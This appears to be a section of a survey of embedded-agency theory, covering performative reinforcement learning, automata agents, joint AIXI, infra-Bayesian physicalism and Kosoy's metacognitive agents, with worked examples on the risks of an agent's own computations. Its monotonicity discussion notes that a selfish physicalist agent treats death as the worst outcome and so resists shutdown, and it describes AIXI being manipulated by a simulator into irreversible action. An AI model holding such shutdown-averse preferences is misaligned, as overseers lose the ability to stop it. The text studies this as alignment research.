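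Performative reinforcement learning applies the same idea to systems that people deploy, observe and retrain. The transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, a, π), where π is the policy in use. A team deploys a policy, records how the world behaves under it, calculates the best policy for that record, and deploys the new one. A policy is stable if this procedure returns the policy it started from, but stability doesn't guarantee a good result. In Newcomb's problem, a team that starts by taking one box finds that the closed box is full and that taking both would have paid $1,001,000. It switches to taking both, the predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the next round of retraining returns the same policy.

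In all these cases the environment responds to what the agent does or would do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives other agents, predictors, markets, users and institutions as examples of what can respond to a policy, and all of these form expectations about behaviour. A battery instead loses charge according to the current the processor draws, which differs between p and q even though the policy is the same.

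The two kinds of dependence can look alike in practice. If a team always runs a given policy with the same program on the same chip, the recorded P(s′ | s, a, π) includes the effects of the heat, the delay and any faults that running it produced. The record becomes wrong when somebody changes the program, as with the robot that learned its battery's drain while running p.

### An automaton inside a grid

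*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea that the environment computes the agent, but restricts the environment enough to prove results about what the agent can do. The environment consists of infinitely many cells, each holding one of a fixed set of symbols, and all but finitely many are blank. It must be universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells.

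In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell is live or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell two steps ahead also requires the states of the 16 cells surrounding those neighbours. The region that can influence a given patch grows with the number of steps.

The agent is an automaton made of three groups of cells, for inputs, outputs and internal state. The laws of the world compute each step of the agent in k steps of the world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the cells that can influence the internal ones within k steps, then the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory, and its surroundings are equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that sees only part of the state. So one can recover the standard boundary between agent and environment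 even in a world that computes the agent.

The condition covers only influences that enter the agent, so internal cells can still affect cells outside. In the Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Suppose a dead input cell has two live neighbours outside the agent, and its only other neighbour that might be live is an internal cell. The input cell comes alive at the next step if that internal cell is live, and stays dead otherwise. Two automata could therefore produce the same output, differ only in that internal cell, and still change the world outside them in different ways.

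The underlying world can therefore represent side effects of execution, including disturbances that spread outwards as heat does. The proof, though, treats the output cells as the agent's only actions. The internal cell's effect doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof counts the entire grid, including the agent's own cells, as the environment's state. The disturbance then passes from one part of the state to another and isn't counted as the agent's action. A designer could stop it by keeping the cells at the agent's edge constant, but the theorem doesn't require this.

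The formalism represents time more directly. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the world may need several steps to simulate one step of the automaton, so the automaton cannot observe or act as quickly as the world changes. Two automata with the same rule for choosing outputs could need different numbers of world steps. Hardware faults are also possible in principle, since a disturbance the agent causes outside itself could return through the input cells and scramble its internal state. The formalism would treat this as an ordinary update, because it defines the automaton's rule for updating itself as whatever the world does to the internal cells.

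Most of the paper concerns limits that come from the agent's size. An automaton with ten internal cells that are each live or dead has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. If its inputs stay constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 of its own steps and repeat itself from then on, so it cannot produce a pattern with a longer period. Any finite automaton has a similar limit. An automaton also has a minimum size, so it cannot read or change arbitrarily small parts of the world.

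Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for agents with such limits, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, and the second term is that length when the program can use the past. The score is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. The agent's capacity limits the score, and an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning. In experiments with an approximate version of the goal, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, while networks with a common nonlinear component did not. Behaviour here means inputs and outputs, so a disturbance from the internal cells affects the score only if it changes an input or output. The experiments could not have revealed such a disturbance, because the agents observed only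 their own actions and had no outside environment.

### One distribution over actions and observations

Another way to reduce the separation is to change what the agent believes. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, introduced earlier, predicts its own actions together with its percepts. Its prediction of the next percept e after history h and action a is a weighted average over hypotheses:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) · νᵢ(e | h, a).

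In ordinary AIXI, each hypothesis's weight depends on how well it predicted past percepts. In joint AIXI, the weight also depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the actions, including the one the agent is considering. An action is therefore evidence about the world. Decision theorists call this evidential decision theory, as opposed to causal decision theory, which considers only what an action would cause.

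This gives the agent an indirect way to account for its own computing. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses. On one, it has been running a heavy calculation that uses 4 units of charge and leads it to wait with probability 0.8. On the other, it has been running a light calculation that uses 1 unit and leads it to wait with probability 0.2. If it considers waiting, the weight of the heavy hypothesis rises to 0.8, and it expects to have used 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 units on computing. If it considers moving, it expects to have used 1.6. Ordinary AIXI would expect 2.5 in both cases. Joint AIXI counts the difference of 1.8 units in favour of moving, although the robot has already used the charge and cannot recover it by moving.

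A hypothesis in joint AIXI can therefore describe heat, delay or a fault if the effect shows up in the sequence of actions and percepts. But the agent chooses only actions, and it cannot compare p and q as ways of choosing them. Its hypotheses also cannot describe its own calculation exactly, because they are all computable to some degree and joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of them.

That mismatch causes the failure described earlier, when an adversary picks joint AIXI's actions. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. The probabilities that the agent assigns to the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs behind them never produce another symbol. If the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. It is an open question whether something similar holds for environments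 that involve chance.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a different repair, which uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will output, even if the program consults the same oracle. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. An agent with a reflective oracle can include itself among its hypotheses, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as those of an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent but seriously limited, because the agent still has unlimited computing power.

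*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends reflective oracles to worlds with several learning agents. Each agent has hypotheses about "universes", which combine its own policy with an environment that may contain other agents. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the correct ones even while the other agents keep changing. With the oracles, a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe can satisfy this condition.

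Because an agent's beliefs about itself and the world are connected, it can use its own choices to predict those of similar agents. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that reasons evidentially expects its twin to choose as it does, so it cooperates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* measures similarity by how much shorter the description of the agents' programs is when they are described together rather than separately. It also shows that a preference for simple universes makes agents expect some similarity, even if no one builds in that expectation.

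This theory uses the programs to predict behaviour and does not account for the resources needed to run them. A hypothesis could describe a robot whose processor overheats while it plans, and the agent could learn to expect the resulting percepts. But the idealized agent itself plans with an oracle that takes no time and gives off no heat, so the theory gives no basis for preferring one method of running that agent over another.

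## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and beliefs about which computations run

AIXI and similar agents state every hypothesis in terms of their own actions and observations. Scientific theories describe the world in terms such as particles and fields, without mentioning what any particular camera will record. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, calls this problem Cartesian privilege, because such an agent reasons as if it occupied a special position in the universe. She and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to remove this privilege. In their theory, a hypothesis describes the universe from outside, and the agent derives from it which computations the universe runs, including the agent's own. The agent can then have beliefs and preferences about whether a program runs.

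### The cost of a privileged position

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) uses the term "bridge rules" for the rules a Cartesian agent needs to get predictions from a physical theory. These rules locate the agent in the universe, translate the world's physical state into the pixels of the agent's camera, and translate the agent's commands into physical events. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules probably take more bits to state than the laws of physics do. AIXI's preference for short hypotheses therefore applies to a long, untidy combination of laws and bridge rules.

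This leads AIXI to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over its camera, turning every pixel black. That event is simple to describe in pixels, so a hypothesis in which a constant of physics changes when it happens might need only 10 bits more than the ordinary hypothesis. AIXI would give it 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, and no observation before the first blackout can lower that ratio. In physical terms, the same hypothesis would have to single out one camera from all the matter in the universe. If that took 1,000 bits, the ratio would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

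A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot treat the theory of evolution as more likely because the theory explains how the agent came to exist. The agent may also be open to manipulation. An agent in some hypothetical universe could simulate AIXI's surroundings and give the simulation shorter bridge rules than the real world has. AIXI might then become confident that it was in the simulation and take an irreversible action that suited the simulator.

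Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that a bridge rule is only a modest amount of data, so AIXI's method of prediction would learn it after similarly few mistakes. They answer that practical learners can be much slower. For example, if an agent earns reward only by entering the correct password, learning time grows exponentially with the password's length. A password of 10 binary digits takes up to about 1,000 attempts, and one of 30 takes up to about a billion.

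### Sets of probability distributions

The theory builds on Kosoy and Appel's earlier work on infra-Bayesianism, a form of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. Embedded agents have this limitation because they are smaller than their environment.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and assigns no probabilities to which of them is right, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It chooses the policy whose expected loss is lowest in the worst case. For example, suppose the chance of rain is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, getting wet is a loss of 10, and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5. Without the umbrella, the expected loss is between 2 and 6. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the umbrella because the worst case, 6, is greater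 than 5. A Bayesian agent that assumed a probability of 0.4 would expect to lose 4 without the umbrella, so it would leave the umbrella at home.

This caution guarantees that if the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case it planned for. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy discussed a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered ones follow a pattern and the agent knows nothing about the others. A Bayesian agent might assume that the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips. If two thirds of them are zeros, this mistake can stop it from learning the pattern in the even-numbered ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even-numbered bits and leave the rest unspecified.

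### How to tell whether a universe runs a program

A hypothesis in the theory connects two sets:

- Γ is the set of computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent cannot run every program, so it does not know which.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states or histories. Each hypothesis can describe them in its own terms, such as atoms or everyday objects.

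The hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. It might specify that the number on a certain screen equals the output of a certain program.

An operation called the bridge transform then adds a third item, α, which is a set of computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program, and α contains those that are consistent with all the information about computation in the physical world. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If α contains one assignment in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered the multiplication in a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

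Kosoy explained to Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on whether the program outputs 0 or 1. Otherwise, there is no reason to conclude that the universe runs it.

Formally, the bridge transform of Θ consists of every distribution over triples (y, α, x) that satisfies two conditions:

1. The computational universe y always belongs to α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ, replace each y with s(y), and discard the cases in which s(y) is outside α. The resulting distribution over pairs (y, x) must belong to Θ.

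Under the second condition, changing an output that the physical world does not reveal never contradicts the hypothesis. Discarding cases can leave a total probability below 1, so Kosoy and Appel use "contributions", which are like distributions but can sum to less than 1.

In a simple example, a universe has two programs, A and B, which each output 0 or 1. The four computational universes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with A's output written first. The physical world consists of one lamp, which is lit if A outputs 1 and dark if A outputs 0. The true outputs are 10, so the lamp is lit.

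| α | Programs that run | Does the bridge transform allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| {10, 11} | A only | Yes |
| {10} | A and B | Yes |
| {00, 10} | B only | No |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Neither | No |

The last two rows fail because s can change 10 to 00, which is in α. That would give a lit lamp and an output of 0 for A, which the hypothesis rules out. The universe must therefore run A. It might also run B, because the lamp could be a rough description of a world whose finer details depend on B.

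A program can also run with some probability. Suppose there is only one program, and the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share 0.3 of their probability on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark", an overlap of 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest possible probability that the program does not run, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6.

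The calculation needs a set of distributions because an agent with a single distribution would, roughly speaking, already have fixed what each program outputs, and the bridge transform would then count every program as always running.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history and returns an action. It uses this code, instead of the bridge rules, to test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers whether the physical world would differ if the code, given a red room as input, chose to raise the right hand instead of the left. If so, the universe runs the agent on that input, and the agent can expect to see a red room.

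In Kosoy's theory, the number of copies of a computation makes no difference. A second server running the same program on the same input doubles the power drawn but adds nothing to the list of computations that occur. Kosoy argues that counting copies leads to puzzles, such as whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors contains two copies of its program.

When the agent evaluates a policy, it assumes that its code will follow that policy only on histories the universe has run it through from the beginning. Without this limit, it would have to consider that someone might be simulating it with false memories, and it could never learn from the past. The agent also assumes this only while its computer returns correct results. If a program corrupts the computer, the agent no longer assumes that its later actions will follow the policy.

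### Preferences about computations

A physicalist agent, like a person, can care about things it never sees, because its loss function L(y, α) depends on which computations run and what they output. For example, a physicalist paperclip maximizer would choose a physical theory in which it could define paperclips, and would want the universe to run computations that simulate that physics with many paperclips.

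It follows that a simulation of a thing counts as much as the thing itself. Filan asked about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the loss function could hardly distinguish between them. She said some people might object, while others might be relieved not to have to explain what makes a simulation less real.

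In the earlier battery robot example, the drain on the battery belongs to Φ, which is not an input to the loss function. A flat battery therefore matters only because of the computations it prevents. If the robot cares about its own experiences, program q is worse for it than program p, because the universe runs its code for 20 steps under q and 50 under p.

The two programs may also differ in their intermediate computations. If a hypothesis treats it as certain that p and q always return the same output, a physical record of one output is also a record of the other, so the outputs alone don't determine which program ran. But if q searches thousands of possible futures and p looks up the answer in a table, running q also reveals the results of thousands of intermediate calculations. If those calculations are among the programs in the hypothesis, α includes the difference.

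This lets an agent object to a computation itself, not just to its effects. Kosoy's example is a computation that is a person suffering, which an agent could care about even if it never observed the person. Ogren discusses the same concern as "mindcrime": a detailed enough simulation might contain a being who suffers, so running it would do harm regardless of how anyone used the result.

Suppose an agent needs to predict how a person would react to terrible news. Program q simulates the person's brain in detail, and program p uses a rule of thumb. Assume they give the same answers and use the same time and power, so even a model that includes the battery assigns them the same value. If the loss function assigns 50 to the simulated distress, running q adds a loss of 50 and running p adds none. Even if p were wrong 10% of the time and each mistake added a loss of 20, its average loss would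 be only 2, and the agent should still prefer it.

Ogren points out that a rule of thumb can narrow down what a computation would produce without running it in full. For example, one can conclude that an experience would be unpleasant without computing exactly how. He adds that too much fear of mindcrime might stop an agent from learning, and suggests that it could ignore the risk on a single trusted computer. The theory can express a preference against running computations that suffer, but it doesn't identify which computations those are. The designers, or whatever process sets the loss function, would have to decide that.

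### The monotonicity principle

The original theory could not represent an aversion to running a computation. In the two-program example, the bridge transform allowed B to run even though the lamp did not depend on it. In general, whenever the transform allows a set α, it also allows every smaller set that contains y, and smaller sets correspond to more computations. The agent can therefore be certain that a program runs, but never that it does not.

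The agent can act on a preference for B to run, but not on a preference against it. Suppose a switch determines whether B controls a second lamp, and the loss is 50 if B runs and 0 otherwise. B runs if the switch is on and might still run if it is off, so the worst-case loss is 50 either way, and the agent has no reason to turn the switch off. If the loss is instead 50 when B does not run and 0 when it does, turning the switch on guarantees a loss of 0, while leaving it off risks a loss of 50.

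The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that the loss must never rise when more computations run. They prove that any other loss function gives the same results as a related one that obeys the principle. The discussion below their post gives the example of an agent that can only experience a red room or a green room. Experiencing neither must be the worst case and experiencing both the best, even if the agent finds the green room unbearable. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome and another copy never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a problem for getting such an agent to shut down.

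They accepted the restriction because a more detailed description of the world can always reveal further computations. For example, Kosoy told Filan that something beneath quantum fields might encode many suffering people. An agent that confidently ruled out a computation might therefore have to reverse its conclusion when it learned more.

Kosoy and Appel offered several responses to the conflict with human values. People may not be perfect physicalists, the mathematics may be wrong, or perhaps everyone should accept the principle's odd consequences. They also suggested that an agent that can never be sure what follows death might rank death above the worst possible outcome. About a year later, Kosoy still described the conflict as the strongest objection to the theory.

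They also argued that the principle might do little practical harm, because an AI that followed it would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, or when it created separate worlds, some of them bad. They saw little incentive for an AI to create such worlds. But an agent does have a reason to run detailed simulations, since they are useful for prediction, so this argument is weakest for mindcrime.

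### What the 2025 revision changes

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose mathematics Ogren credits to Kosoy, removes the restriction. It calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one, which starts from the largest sets α that the liberal version allows. The conservative transform in effect assumes that a computation does not run unless the hypothesis requires it to. Further steps restore uncertainty about any output that the physical world does not reveal.

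In the example with the switch off, {10, 11} remains and {10} does not, so the agent concludes that B does not run. If running B causes a loss of 50, the agent now loses 50 with the switch on and nothing with it off, so it turns the switch off. Ogren proves that the new operation can produce every belief of a certain consistent type, including beliefs that particular programs are not running. The main requirement is that a belief cannot specify a program's output with confidence unless the universe runs the program. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas the original version covered only agents that cared about their best-off copy.

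The conservative version loses a useful property of the liberal version, under which a more informative hypothesis never leads to new possibilities. Ogren's counterexample has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. If the agent knows nothing about which universe is correct, the conservative version gives the confident answer that α is {1, 2} and that physics has no connection with computation. If the agent then learns that universe 1 is correct, the answer changes to {1}, which was previously ruled out.

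This matters for side effects that nobody has noticed. In the lamp example, the conservative version rules out B because the hypothesis describes only lamps. If B is running in some wiring behind the wall, the agent will be confident and wrong unless it also gives weight to a more detailed hypothesis. Under the original theory, the agent could not avoid any computation because it suspected too readily that computations were running. The revision can make the agent rely too much on a coarse description, but this problem seems easier to tolerate because better descriptions can correct it.

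Kosoy now uses the name Formal Computational Realism for the theory.

### Other criticisms

Many readers find the theory hard to assess. Commenters on the original post said they wanted to understand it but found a lot of mathematics and few basic examples. Someone replied that Appel was working on a textbook. David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) advises newcomers to attempt the theory's questions in their own way before spending months on its technical details. This advice doesn't show that the theorems are wrong, but it is relevant to how much outside scrutiny they have received.

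Another commenter asked what the physical states are for, since the agent discards them before it calculates its loss. The reply was that they help determine which hypotheses count as simple, and that the theory could perhaps be reformulated without them but would still need the bridge transform.

Kosoy and Appel ask whether it is an objective fact that a universe runs a computation. If a hypothesis includes some fact about a program's output, the bridge transform always treats that fact as physically present, even though the hypothesis is only one agent's belief. They tentatively answer that once an agent learns the fact, its physical state records it, and another agent who knows this should agree. They leave a formal treatment to future work.

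### What is proved and what is missing

Most of the proofs concern the bridge transform on finite sets. The transform always exists, and discarding α from its result gives back the original hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel also prove that the theory agrees with the standard one when there is a Cartesian boundary and the environment responds only to what the agent does. In that case, a selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent would. The result also holds for an agent with a general-purpose computer, provided that the programs on it are independent of the agent's decisions. If the agent simulates itself, it should expect to experience the simulation, and the two theories diverge.

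Infra-Bayesian physicalism also scores source code by the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well as the policy the code computes. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. But the comparison attributes both policies to the same source code. If running q drains the battery equally under every policy, the drain affects both policies being compared, and q need not score lower than p.

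No one has proved a bound on how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns. Kosoy told Filan she expected a simple bound to guarantee that if an experiment with almost no downside would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent does as well as if it had known from the start. She expected the same for a computation whose result would help, as long as running it has no downside, which sets aside side effects of execution. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism, which still needs a suitable definition of regret. He also speculates that advanced AI systems may come to behave like physicalist agents, but no theorem supports this. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to physics, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

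Infra-Bayesian physicalism also lacks a practical algorithm. Kosoy expects the difficulty of computing a good policy to depend on the range of hypotheses, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a narrow range can make the problem easy and AIXI's range makes it impossible. The difficulty of computing the bridge transform itself is an open question. A direct search would quickly become infeasible, because n programs with two possible outputs each give 2ⁿ computational universes and 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets α. Two programs give 16 sets, and ten give about 10³⁰⁸.

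## Learning by running programs, and the case for ignoring their side effects

Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no proof that its agents learn. One obstacle is the possibility of traps, which every theory of learning faces. A learner has to make mistakes before it can do well, so a proof usually shows that the mistakes reduce its reward only slightly in the long run. If there is a trap, no such proof is possible, because a single mistake can lose the agent all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Kosoy proposes letting the agent learn about computations, which it can run as often as it likes. This works only if running a program does no lasting harm, so her definition of learning leaves out the side effects of the agent's experiments.

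### What traps prevent

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the problem with two possible worlds and two actions, A and B. Each action sends the agent permanently into a state with a fixed reward. In the first world, A leads to a reward of 0 and B to a reward of 1, and in the second the rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses A with probability x loses an average of x per step in the first world and 1 − x in the second. One of these losses is always at least 0.5, so no policy does well in both worlds. Further experience doesn't help, because the agent cannot undo its first action.

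Standard regret bounds avoid this case by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy points out that this assumption fails in real environments, where an agent that jumps off a cliff can't return to its earlier state.

An agent that cannot safely find out which world it is in can still act on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. If it gives the first world a probability of 0.9, it should choose B. In larger problems, the best policy given the prior is very hard to work out. With traps, even approximating it is NP-hard, so every known method becomes impractically slow on some large problems. This is true even when there are only a few candidate worlds and nothing in them happens by chance. But finding the best policy is a mathematical problem, which the agent can investigate by running programs.

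### The metacognitive agent

A metacognitive agent has the usual actions and observations, plus an internal interface for running any program and reading its output. Kosoy first called the model Turing reinforcement learning, but dropped the name because "reinforcement learning" implies an environment without traps. In an interview with Will Petillo, she listed metacognitive agents among the ideas she hopes will fill the gaps in AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory.

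A metacognitive agent treats the outputs of the programs it runs as data. In addition to deciding whether another computation is worth running, as in metareasoning, it uses each output to predict what other programs would return. It can connect these predictions to its beliefs about the outside world.

Suppose a robot can cross a frozen river or take a long detour. Crossing is worth 10 if the ice holds and −1,000 if it breaks, and the detour is worth 4. The robot's prior is a program that generates possible worlds. The robot runs this program 10,000 times, and the ice breaks in 300 of the worlds. The expected value of crossing is therefore 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −20.3, so the robot learns from simulated accidents to take the detour, without having a real one.

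But the robot has learned only what its prior implies. If the prior describes ice badly, every simulated river has the same fault, and more runs will not reveal it. Kosoy expects the method to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour, which is the best behaviour given the agent's starting beliefs. If the world contains traps, that may be far from the best behaviour for the world as it actually is.

The agent doesn't have to run every program that matters to it. Kosoy suggests building on research into automata. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. One runs the automaton on a chosen input. The other checks a complete description of the automaton and, if the description is wrong, returns an input on which it fails. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states. An agent has nobody to supply the inputs on which its description fails,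 but it can search for them by testing the description on random inputs. If the description is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Kosoy compares this approach with Garrabrant's logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved. Logical induction learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, and its guarantees apply in the limit of unlimited time, with no useful bound on how long learning takes. A metacognitive agent chooses which programs to run, so it can focus on those that affect its goals. Kosoy argues that it could also use what it learns to improve its own learning algorithm.

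She bases all of this on the approximation that most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects when they run. Under this approximation, an agent that survives long enough in the outside world can learn most facts about computations. She mentions code that exploits a hardware flaw as a likely exception.

### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

Kosoy has also proposed a definition of learning for infra-Bayesian physicalism. It applies to an agent with three parts:

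- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs experiments, such as a rough simulation of a plan.
- The Learner is the learning algorithm. It tells the Simulator which programs to start and stop, reads the results, and writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller runs that program and handles the agent's actions and observations in the outside world.

During training, the Learner and the Simulator work together for a period τ without outside observations. The Controller then takes over. The robot at the river would run its 10,000 simulated crossings during training, and the Learner would write a program that takes the detour.

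The agent starts with a range of hypotheses about what programs output, and a prior about the physical universe that depends on those outputs. The definition requires it to learn only about the outputs, because traps make learning about the physical universe impossible in general. In simplified form, the requirement is

(1/N) Σ loss(τ) ≤ (1/N) Σ [best(τ) + w(τ) · ε(Θ, N)],

where both sums run over training times τ from 0 to N − 1. The terms have the following meanings:

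- loss(τ) is the agent's expected loss after training for time τ, if the hypothesis Θ about outputs is correct.
- best(τ) is the lowest expected loss that any policy for the Learner could achieve at τ, given how the agent behaved at shorter training times.
- ε(Θ, N) is the regret bound, which must shrink to 0 as N grows.
- w(τ) is the weight of the worlds in which at least one copy of the agent exists and has behaved as intended up to τ.

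If w is 0.01 throughout and ε is 0.1, the agent can lose at most 0.001 more than the best policy on average. Without w in the bound, the agent could behave badly in the rare worlds where it exists and still satisfy the bound, because those worlds contribute little to the average.

The bound can be looser for hypotheses that are longer to describe or that take more computation to test. Some facts can't be learned by running programs at all. If a program never halts, no run, however long, can show that it won't halt later. Kosoy doesn't require the agent to learn anything about such programs.

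### How the definition leaves the experiments out

To calculate its expected loss, the agent has to suppose that it behaves in a certain way. It could suppose that the Learner sends particular commands to the Simulator. The loss from a command to run a dangerous program would then include whatever the program did to the machine.

Kosoy instead fixes the combined output of the three parts. For every possible series of outside observations, the agent supposes that it takes the action that would result if the Learner followed a given policy while connected to the real Simulator and Controller. It supposes nothing about the commands the Learner is currently sending. Suppose one training method runs a thousand light experiments and another runs a million that strain the processor, but the Controller behaves identically under both. The agent supposes the same actions in each case, so the main term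 of the calculation gives both methods the same loss.

Kosoy has other reasons for fixing the combined output. Someone might run a copy of the Learner's code with a fake Simulator that returns false results. The Learner could learn nothing if it had to allow for that possibility, so the supposition covers only copies connected to the real Simulator. The Controller has to be real too, because otherwise the agent's actions would have no definite meaning in the outside world.

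For shorter training times, the agent does suppose that the Learner sent particular commands, since those commands are already in the past. The comparison can still leave out damage. Suppose a run with ten minutes of training damages the processor and makes a later run with twenty minutes go worse. At twenty minutes, the agent's loss rises, but best(τ) rises too, because it takes the earlier damage as given. At ten minutes, the calculation leaves out the later run. Kosoy made the definition short-sighted in this way to avoid dealing with traps in training time.

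The Controller's own side effects are less clear. Kosoy says the optimization accounts for which algorithm the Controller runs, but not for how the hardware implements it. But the supposition specifies only the Controller's actions. The battery robot would choose the same actions whether the Learner gave it program p or program q, so the formula does not seem to favour p.

### A one-in-a-million risk

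Kosoy's first reason for ignoring side effects is that counting them usually conflicts with the unlimited experimentation that learning needs. The regret bound has to shrink to 0, and the agent can achieve this only by running more and more experiments. If each one has a fixed chance q of doing irreversible harm, independent of the others, the chance of no harm after n experiments is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn).

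The table shows this chance when q is one in a million. It also shows the typical error, about 1/(2√n), when the agent estimates a probability near one half from n random samples.

| Experiments | Typical error | Chance of no irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00016 | 0.005% |

Each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many experiments, so an agent that keeps learning will almost certainly cause irreversible harm eventually. This supports Kosoy's argument that no guarantee of vanishing regret can hold if the risk per experiment stays fixed and the harm counts toward regret.

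However, an agent that counts side effects can still do well by stopping early. Suppose irreversible harm costs 1, and errors in the agent's estimates cost 1/(2√n). As long as qn is small, the total expected loss is about

qn + 1/(2√n),

which is lowest when n = (1/(4q))^(2/3). With q at one in a million, the agent should stop after about 4,000 experiments, and its total loss is about 0.012. On hardware a thousand times safer, it should run about 400,000 experiments and would lose about 0.0012. The loss never reaches 0 for any fixed q, so this agent fails a definition that requires vanishing regret, but most designers would be happy with it.

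An agent that ignores the risk and runs ten million experiments satisfies the definition much better. The loss from its estimates is only 0.00016. A score that leaves out side effects would include only that loss, but the agent's actual expected loss is close to 1.

### Assumptions that would restore a guarantee

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a flaw that any experiment would trigger, and that otherwise no experiment can harm it. The chance of no harm then stays at 99.9999% however many experiments the agent runs. Real risks probably fall between these two cases, because some dangers come from the machine and others from particular programs.

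A guarantee is also possible if the risks shrink fast enough. If every risk is below 1, the agent has a nonzero chance of avoiding harm forever exactly when the risks add up to a finite total. For example, if the i-th experiment has a risk of one in a million divided by i², the total is about 1.6 in a million, and the agent avoids harm forever with a probability of about 99.9998%. If the divisor is i instead, the total grows without limit, and harm is certain to occur eventually. But the total is still below 3 in 100,000 after a trillion experiments, so an agent can be safe in practice even without the guarantee.

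Repeating an old experiment under the same conditions is probably safe, but it teaches the agent little. To keep learning, the agent needs to run new programs, and for the risks to shrink, it would have to get better at recognizing dangerous ones without running them.

An agent could start from programs already known to be safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes this for outward actions, calling it an "expanding safety envelope". The agent explores the known safe actions, which may reveal more safe actions, and so on. A guarantee then compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe. The same approach could work for computations. A designer might begin with short programs under strict limits on time and power, and relax the limits as evidence accumulates.

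This weakens the guarantee, because the agent may never run the program that would have helped it most. Kosoy also notes that if the agent considers a rich range of possible worlds, it can establish only approximately that a new action is safe. Each expansion of the envelope would therefore carry some risk, and that risk would have to shrink quickly enough from one expansion to the next to keep the total small.

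To guard against programs that exploit hardware flaws, Kosoy suggests slightly randomizing the code that runs each time. Suppose a flaw responds to one exact sequence of instructions, and the agent can write a program in 1,000 equivalent ways, one of which contains that sequence. A fixed choice could be certain to trigger the flaw, while a random choice has a 0.1% chance of triggering it. But the risk adds up over many experiments. If the agent runs 1,000 such programs, the chance that at least one triggers a flaw is about 63%.

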